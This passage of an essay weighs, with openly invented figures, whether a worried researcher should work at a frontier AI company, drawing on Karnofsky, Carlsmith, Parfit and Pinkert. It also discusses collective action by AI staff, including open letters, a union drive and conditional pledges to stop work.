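An example with invented figures shows how much it matters whether a careful company replaces a careless one or joins the race alongside it. Suppose four careless companies each add 1.25 percentage points to the risk of extinction, or 5 points in total, while a careful one would add only 0.5. If the careful company replaced a careless one, the total would fall to 4.25 points. If it joined the other four, the total would rise to 5.5. If its arrival also made the others hurry, and each became 10 percent more dangerous, the total would be 6. In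 that last case, it would have to make its rivals at least 18 percent safer to do more good than harm, by inventing precautions that they copied or by helping to get them regulated.

### Karnofsky's case for a careful competitor

Holden Karnofsky thinks a company can do this. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's former employer, and joined Anthropic in 2025. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he rates humanity's handling of AI as close to zero out of ten. But he believes too many AI companies don't want to slow down at all, because they don't believe in the risks or don't care. He therefore rejects the common picture of companies that would all like to slow down but can't trust each other to. If Anthropic dropped out, he says, the companies that don't want to slow down would be delighted and would find it easier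 to hire.

The host, Rob Wiblin, asked Karnofsky whether the others might feel less pressure to rush if one leading competitor were gone. Karnofsky thought AI progress would slow mainly because fewer people would be working on it. He expected that if everyone who shares his worries stayed away from AI companies, AI would slow slightly, which he would welcome in itself, but things would be worse overall.

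His estimate leaves room for disagreement. If a year's delay lowers the risk by 1 percentage point, as assumed earlier, even a one-month delay would save about 6.7 million lives in expectation. The mass departure would then be bad overall only if it raised the risk in other ways by more than a twelfth of a percentage point. That is quite possible if the people who left were responsible for most of the industry's precautions. But many of them could continue safety research at universities, charities or government institutes, so only the part of their work that requires a job at a frontier company counts in favour of staying.

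Karnofsky describes three ways an AI company can help by being a serious competitor. It can invent precautions that are cheap enough for others to adopt. It can attract staff by being responsible, which puts pressure on rivals to be responsible too. And it can tell the world how the most powerful models behave. He compares the first to the campaigns for cage-free eggs that Open Philanthropy funded, which worked because the change was cheap. A few protesters could get a food company to promise to change its suppliers, and Karnofsky guesses that companies kept half or more of these promises.

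The comparison also shows that the strategy stops working if making superintelligence safe requires years of delay, because delay is expensive and companies that don't believe in the danger won't copy it. Karnofsky himself thinks only government policy could reduce the risk to a low level. Carlsmith is similarly wary of any argument that relies on Anthropic doing something good at a crippling cost to its business. He thinks a time may come when the company should drop out of the race unilaterally, and wishes he were more confident that it would.

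### More careful than Bob

Karnofsky and Carlsmith both have to explain why their reasoning isn't just as good when a competitor uses it. Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of AI, illustrated the problem in *Time* in 2023 with a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. They could all reach the shore by walking carefully. But one person, who knows that sprinting might break the ice, is sure he can sprint more carefully than Bob, who might also sprint and is presumably thinking the same thing.

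If five companies each believe they are the most careful, at least four are wrong, so a company's confidence in its own care is almost no evidence of it. The fifth may still be right, and a defender can reasonably ask critics to look at what each company does rather than what it says. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start the company in 2021 and have long presented it as the more responsible of the two. Coxon, who has worked at both, describes them as racing each other, but Huamani notes that Anthropic had recently said it was acting to put safety before speed where they conflict.

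People who act on this defence can also help make it true. When a careful company releases a better model, its rivals have a reason to hurry, and their hurrying gives the next careful person a reason to join. Glover calls self-reinforcing effects like this spirals, and warns that it is hard to tell where they start or how fast they will grow. Karnofsky would reply that the other companies were going to sprint anyway, in which case Anthropic can't be making them sprint much faster. Carlsmith agrees that some competitors would charge ahead regardless, and uses this to resist the argument that a company should act as it wants all the others to act. Grace thinks people have barely explored ways of agreeing to stop, which makes it early to conclude that rivals can't be stopped.

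Money may also affect how people answer this question. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and has a large financial stake in the company, as he tells his listeners. He adds that nobody would see him as neutral no matter where he worked. Carlsmith expects his salary, his shares and his colleagues' opinions to influence his judgement. He tries to limit this by making sure he can afford to leave and by staying in touch with people who disagree with him. He also got Anthropic to agree that he needs its approval only for public writing about his own work there. He has kept publishing essays on AI since he started, so he can still write publicly, but this doesn't show whether the job has affected what he thinks.

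The safer-hands defence depends unusually heavily on self-assessment, because it requires people to judge that they are more careful than the stranger who would otherwise have their job. That judgement can be right even if the person making it is biased, but Glover discusses a general worry that people who decide by subtle calculation will tend to calculate in their own favour. As a solution, he considers keeping such reasoning among the few people who can handle it, according to lecture notes on his paper from Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021). Carlsmith instead publishes his reasoning, which lets readers check it but also gives less scrupulous engineers something to quote. He does warn against one bad version of the defence, which adds "and I want to be part of the action".

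One reader of Carlsmith's post called it a full justification for *not* working at Anthropic and accused him of straining to defend a decision he knew was wrong. Another replied that Carlsmith had simply weighed the arguments differently. The first reader's better point was that Carlsmith could have worked for an international treaty instead. Carlsmith says the value of his alternatives accounts for much of his uncertainty, but he keeps the details private. He is entitled to do so, but readers then can't check the comparison that matters most.

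### How much safer would Mira have to be?

Mira's own case is easier to calculate. Let p be the chance that her company replaces her, and q the replacement's productivity compared with hers. Suppose that because she is careful, her work is less dangerous than the same amount of work by the replacement, by a fraction c. Then 40,000 × (1 − c) people die in expectation if she stays, and 40,000 × p × q if she leaves. Staying is better only if

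c > 1 − pq

| Mira's replacement | How much less dangerous her work must be |
|---|---|
| Certain, and equally productive | Any amount |
| 99% likely, 99% as productive | 2% |
| 90% likely, 95% as productive | 14.5% |
| 50% likely, 95% as productive | 52.5% |
| Nobody | More than 100% |

The last row means that her work would have to make the world safer, not just less unsafe. So the defence is most convincing for people who are easy to replace, and weak for a star researcher with a $100 million offer. Slack doesn't change these thresholds, because it shrinks the harm Mira does and the harm Max would do by the same factor.

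The table compares staying with leaving and doing nothing useful elsewhere. If Mira could save an expected 3,000 lives by working for a safety institute, the 14.5 percent in the middle row would rise to 22 percent.

It is also unclear what being 14.5 percent less dangerous would involve. If Mira does harm only by bringing superintelligence forward, writing careful code doesn't reduce that harm, and may increase it by preventing failed training runs. She would have to work more slowly, deceiving her employer every day like Glover's chemist, and a manager who noticed could give the job to Max. The defence suits people whose decisions directly affect safety, such as how long to test a model, whether to report a worrying result or who can access the model's code.

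Mira therefore needs evidence about her decisions more than about her character. Her case would be stronger if she had delayed a training run to investigate a warning sign, her managers had accepted the delay, and colleagues in similar jobs had let similar signs pass. It would be weaker if she had raised concerns several times and nothing had changed, or if the runner-up for her job was as worried about AI as she is, which she could ask the hiring manager about. She could also look at what happened after other careful people left. Careful staff probably matter if those teams then dropped precautions, and probably don't if the teams carried on as before, unless the people who left had already made the precautions routine.

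Mira should look for cases where the company gave something up for safety. A published policy is weak evidence because, as Carlsmith points out, a company can revise it when competition gets harder. A release that the company held back for months while a rival took its customers would be much better evidence, and so would a precaution that rivals copied and would not have adopted otherwise. Mira could also write down now what would make her leave, and show it to a friend outside the industry who can remind her of it when her shares are worth more.

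## What changes when researchers can act together?

Nearly every calculation so far has held the choices of the other 9,999 staff fixed. But they all face the same choice as Mira, and the group can do badly even if each of them makes the best choice available.

Parfit explains how this happens in the 1988 draft in which he stopped appealing to the effects of groups. He imagines a map on which higher ground means a better outcome. When people have together failed to reach the summit, one person who moves alone may go up if the group is on a slope, stay level if it is in a flat valley, or go down if it is on a lower peak. Individuals can move only along rows and columns, like rooks in chess, but people acting together can also move diagonally, like a queen.

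Parfit's name for the lower peak is Regan's case, after the philosopher Donald Regan. With two people who can each carry on or refuse, the outcomes are:

| | Flat valley | Regan's case |
|---|---|---|
| Both carry on | Second-best | Second-best |
| Only one refuses | Second-best | Bad |
| Both refuse | Best | Best |

In Regan's case, if you are going to carry on, my best option is to carry on too, and the same is true for you. So we can both act rightly and still end up with less than we could have had. Regan thought this was a flaw in consequentialism. Parfit disagreed, because what you do is part of my circumstances when I ask what *I* should do, but not when we ask what *we* should do.

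In a flat valley, refusing can't make things worse and might make them better, so even a slight chance that the other person joins is reason enough to refuse. In Regan's case, I have to predict what you will do. Parfit thought this was easy for two people who know that they want the same thing, since each will expect the other to aim for the one best outcome, which stands out or, in the economist Thomas Schelling's term, is "salient".

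Parfit describes two rescuers who can't communicate and will save nobody unless they choose the same one of three plans. One plan saves nine people and the other two save ten each. Both rescuers should pick the plan that saves nine, even though it saves fewer people, because it stands out from the other two. People who want to slow AI down could be in a similar position. They might do better with a modest demand that they all expect each other to support than with two bolder ones that split them.

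Parfit's solution works less well for Mira because her colleagues don't all agree that stopping would be best.

### Where does quitting put Mira?

If an equally good and equally careful engineer would replace Mira at once, the only effect of her leaving by herself is that she loses her salary. On most of the earlier figures, though, her leaving helps even if nobody joins her. With a 90 percent chance of a replacement who is 95 percent as productive, for example, it saves 5,800 lives in expectation.

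She is in Regan's case if her leaving would deprive her company of an influential cautious voice. Suppose her work is 20 percent less dangerous than the same amount of work by her replacement. Then 32,000 people die in expectation if she stays and 34,200 if she alone leaves, a difference of 2,200 lives.

Now suppose that a large enough group of staff would remove the full 5 points of risk, or 400 million expected deaths, by refusing together. Mira should still leave if there is more than about a 1 in 180,000 chance that her departure would complete such a group. That threshold is higher than before, but still low. Only the chance that her own departure makes the difference counts, so if 5,000 colleagues are going to walk out whatever she does, their walkout doesn't count in favour of hers.

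### Ann, Ben and the river

Mira might be certain that nobody will join her. Pinkert (2015), in *What If I Cannot Make a Difference (and Know It)*, takes up this case with a story about two factory owners, Ann and Ben, who each employ 100 people beside a river. If either of them pollutes it, the fish die and 100 people downstream lose their living. An owner who produces cleanly while the other pollutes goes out of business. These are the numbers of livelihoods that survive:

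| | Ben pollutes | Ben produces cleanly |
|---|---|---|
| Ann pollutes | 200 | 100 |
| Ann produces cleanly | 100 | 300 |

If Ann thinks there is more than a one in three chance that Ben will produce cleanly, she should do so too. But Pinkert supposes that she knows Ben will pollute whatever she does, and that Ben knows the same about her. Kagan's expected-value argument can't help here because neither is uncertain about what the other will do.

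Kagan thought people almost never know this much, but Pinkert replies that they can often learn it from the market. A rich warlord who has a fixed number of child soldiers to arm will buy the same number of weapons even if one dealer refuses to sell. Each dealer can know this, just as an engineer might know that her company will fill her post.

Pinkert thinks that Ann and Ben both do the right thing by polluting, given what the other will do. Ann's fault is that she would pollute even if Ben didn't. He therefore adds a requirement about character, that people should also be disposed to do what is best if others behave differently. If Ann is willing to produce cleanly alongside Ben, but Ben would pollute whatever she did, only Ben is at fault. Ann can keep polluting to save her workers' jobs. Under a theory that required her to do her part regardless, they would lose those jobs for no benefit.

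Pinkert proves that when people who know all the relevant facts fail to produce the best outcome together, at least one of them is at fault. In the two-person case, at least one person, say Ann, could have done her part in the best joint plan but didn't. If doing it would have improved the outcome, she acted wrongly. If it wouldn't have, that is because Ben would have failed to do his part, so he lacks the right disposition. Pinkert then extends the proof to any number of people by adding them one at a time.

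So Mira can ask herself whether she would stop if enough of the others did, which she can answer without knowing anything about the labour market. If she would carry on anyway because she enjoys the work or wants her shares to rise, "the others won't stop" isn't her real reason for staying.

However, all 10,000 staff could be sincerely willing to stop if the others did, and still keep working because none of them knows the others are willing. Pinkert's proof assumes that people would know if others acted differently, which isn't true when they choose simultaneously without seeing each other. If they can talk first, he thinks they should do so and reach an agreement.

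Pinkert also suggests that people ought to make their willingness to act together known, although he doesn't argue for this in detail. An arms dealer could sign a contract not to sell to the warlord if a certain number of other dealers sign it too, or could simply stop selling as a signal. Pinkert accepts that the signal may not be worth sending if people would lose their jobs and no other dealer is interested. AI researchers are better placed than Ann and Ben because they can talk to each other at work.

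### Choosing for everyone who thinks alike

According to another argument, Mira should act as she would want everyone who reasons like her to act. Suppose 1,000 of the staff share her evidence and values so closely that they nearly always reach the same conclusion. Under some theories of rational choice, she should decide as if she were deciding for all 1,000, even though her decision doesn't cause theirs. If the added risk is proportional to the number of staff and nobody replaces them, she should then weigh 40 million expected deaths rather than 40,000.

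Philosophers disagree about whether a correlation like this can give anyone a reason to act. A critic would say that Mira can't change what the other 999 do by resigning. In practice, the correlation is also likely to be weaker than in the example, because two people who read the same warnings can have very different financial obligations.

Carlsmith, who joined Anthropic despite his fears about AI, considers a version of this argument for companies. It treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company gains by racing whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if all had held back. It concludes that Anthropic should follow the policy it wants every company to follow. Carlsmith replies that some competitors, judging by what they say, would keep racing no matter what Anthropic did. Their decisions don't vary with Anthropic's, so Anthropic can't treat its own choice as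 a choice for them.

That is a good reply to anyone who assumes that all the companies would stop together. But how good it is depends on how many would race regardless. Suppose again that five companies are racing and any three are enough to cause a catastrophe. If two would race regardless and the other three reason alike, the three should stop, because two can't cause the catastrophe alone. If three would race regardless, the other two can't prevent the catastrophe by stopping.

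The argument can also imply that Mira should stay. The people who reason as she does are mostly the worried ones, and Holden Karnofsky expects things would get worse if they all left. If he is right, their best policy might be to stay and jointly refuse particular kinds of work.

### What AI staff have done together

A chief executive determined to race still needs engineers, who may not want to race. The clearest test of their power so far came in November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Within three days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Microsoft had said it would hire them all. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

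OpenAI could have replaced almost any one of these people, but not 700 of them in a week. Whether an engineer is replaceable therefore depends on how many others leave with her. The example also shows that a group can win even when, by the end, hardly any one member makes a difference. The last person to sign added nothing to the threat, since 700 names would frighten the board as much as 701. The early signatures probably did more, because each made it safer for the next person to sign.

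The staff had unusual advantages. They had another employer waiting, and many held shares that would have lost much of their value if the company collapsed. An engineer who threatens to give up frontier work altogether has neither. The staff also used their power to overrule a board that was supposed to put the company's mission before profit, so their action isn't evidence that staff will use the same power to make AI safer.

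In April 2025, about ten former OpenAI employees joined an open letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the company from taking control away from its nonprofit parent. In May, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. The former employees had no work to withhold, but they could appeal to officials with legal power over the company. It is hard to say how much the letter contributed, because the officials were already looking into the plan.

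In July 2026, a much larger group signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reports that the first signatories included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The number of signatories soon reached 1,171. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, so signing didn't put the two companies' staff in conflict with their employers.

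*Pacing the Frontier* may still have been useful. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote in the comments published with it that he signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. People have common knowledge of something when they all know it, know that the others know it, and so on. But no signatory named conditions under which they promised to stop working. Mira can learn from the statement that many colleagues are worried, but not how many would act, or when.

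*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen sources, reports that by November many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. Some expect researchers to solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks are.

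Reports like this give Mira another reason to doubt that the other 9,999 will stay. But "many" doesn't tell her how many, and colleagues who agree with someone who talks anonymously to a journalist can't easily find that person. The employees also lack a shared demand. One proposal is to keep the strongest models inside the companies, but an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." If that is right, staff who refused only to help release models would leave much of the danger in place. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow down releases.

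Staff at Google DeepMind in London are seeking a more permanent way to act together through a recognised union. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), two unions applied on November 12 to the government body that can order a vote on whether the company must recognise them. The unions complained that managers had ignored the staff, while the company said it had acted in good faith throughout. Steinhorn (2026) writes in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that the union would represent 1,200 staff, compared with about 1,000 in the earlier report. The campaign began largely because of military uses of AI, and the organisers want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds.

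A right like this would change the situation of someone who refuses alone. If Mira could turn down a project and keep her job, her company would keep her cautious voice, so refusing might put her in a flat valley, whereas quitting would have put her in Regan's case. But her manager could still give the project to somebody else, so the right would affect the project itself only if enough people used it.

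### Where is one more organiser useful?

Mira has limited time, and could spend it on a union, a public warning or a campaign for new laws. Nye and colleagues would compare these options by their expected benefits. They illustrate this with a worker who can organise either the day shift or the night shift. The day shift needs three organisers. Three parents will volunteer if a childcare bill passes, which has a 50 percent chance, and none will if it doesn't. The worker's help is useless in either case, because there will be three organisers without them or only one with them. The night shift needs four organisers, and the worker has a 50 percent chance of persuading three others to join, so the worker should choose the night shift.

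Nye and colleagues use this case against Nefsky's view that the reason to help is stronger when the outcome is more open. Success is equally uncertain on both shifts, but the worker can make a difference on only one. Similarly, Mira should look for a group that is short of people like her, not just the most important cause or the one with the most supporters.

Persuading colleagues to leave can save far more lives than resigning alone. If Mira has a 10 percent chance of persuading 100 colleagues like her to leave, and each departure saves 5,800 lives in expectation, her efforts save 58,000 in expectation, ten times as many as her own resignation. The true figure may be higher, because 100 researchers are harder to replace than one. She may need to stay for a while to organise this, but that is also a very convenient reason for staying, so she should check it against how many people she has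 persuaded so far.

Signing a letter is easier but usually does less. Suppose *Pacing the Frontier* raised the chance of an effective international agreement by one percentage point, and that such an agreement would remove the full 5 points of added risk. That would save 4 million lives in expectation, or about 3,400 for each of the 1,171 signatures. This is less than the 5,800 that Mira could save by leaving, and the last few signatures probably add less than the average.

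It is also unclear whether good deeds of this kind can make up for taking part in the harm. Nye and colleagues allow that reasons not to harm people may be stronger than reasons to help them. If so, Mira's campaigning would not justify her work by saving only slightly more lives than the work takes. She would still have a reason to stop, just as a factory owner who lobbies for clean rivers has a reason to stop polluting one.

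If Mira speaks out under her own name, colleagues who share her doubts can count her, which they can't do if she disagrees quietly. If 2,000 staff have private doubts and each thinks only 50 others do, they may all conclude that a joint refusal is hopeless. A public statement corrects this mistake a little, and Mira doesn't have to resign to make one, though she might lose her job for it.

### "I will stop if enough others do"

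A conditional pledge lets people say exactly what would make them act. Suppose the 10,000 staff would stop work on frontier models under these conditions:

| Would stop if the total reached | Number of people | Number willing at that total |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 300 | 300 |
| 2,000 | 1,200 | 1,500 |
| 4,200 | 3,000 | 4,500 |
| 8,000 | 2,000 | 6,500 |
| Never | 3,500 | |

If they wait to see what the others do, nobody stops, because even the 300 most willing people need to see 500 stop first. But if everyone pledges in advance to stop if enough people do, 4,500 people will have agreed to stop at a total of 4,200 or fewer, so they can all stop together. That would leave 5,500 staff, fewer than the 6,000 who were enough to add the full 5 points of risk in an earlier example. If the companies couldn't replace the others in time, the pledge would prevent some or all of that risk.

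The pledge also protects Mira from being the only one to refuse. If too few people sign, she stays in her job and her company keeps its cautious engineer. This makes Regan's case close to a flat valley, where even a slight chance of success is reason enough to act. Her chance might not be slight. If she thinks the number of pledges is equally likely to be any of 1,000 figures around 4,200, hers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one that reaches the target. If reaching it would remove the full 5 points, her pledge would save 400,000 lives in expectation.

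Much depends on choosing the right target. If it were 1,500, the worried people might all leave while the other 8,500 carried on with less caution than before. People could sign a pledge with a target of 8,000 just to look good, since nobody would ever have to act on it. The pledge is also fragile. If 301 of the 4,500 backed out, the total would fall to 4,199 and nobody would stop. Somebody trustworthy would have to keep the names secret until the total reached the target, so that companies couldn't fire the first few hundred signatories.

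A pledge like this could also become less effective. As AI agents take over more of the research, companies will need fewer people to continue it, so a larger share of the staff would have to stop at once for the pledge to work.

Companies could also make conditional pledges to each other, but each would need a way to check that its rivals had really stopped. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* would presumably want governments to help develop such checks. Even then, a pledge can't bind a company that refuses to sign it. Carlsmith supports using coordination and enforcement to stop anyone from building superintelligence until people understand far better how to do it safely. His point that some competitors would race regardless is therefore a better argument for binding rules than for joining the race.

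Mira can combine the pledge with the rules. The staff could promise to stop work unless their employers publicly supported a binding agreement and accepted inspections. The OpenAI employees made the same kind of threat in 2023 and got what they wanted without having to leave.
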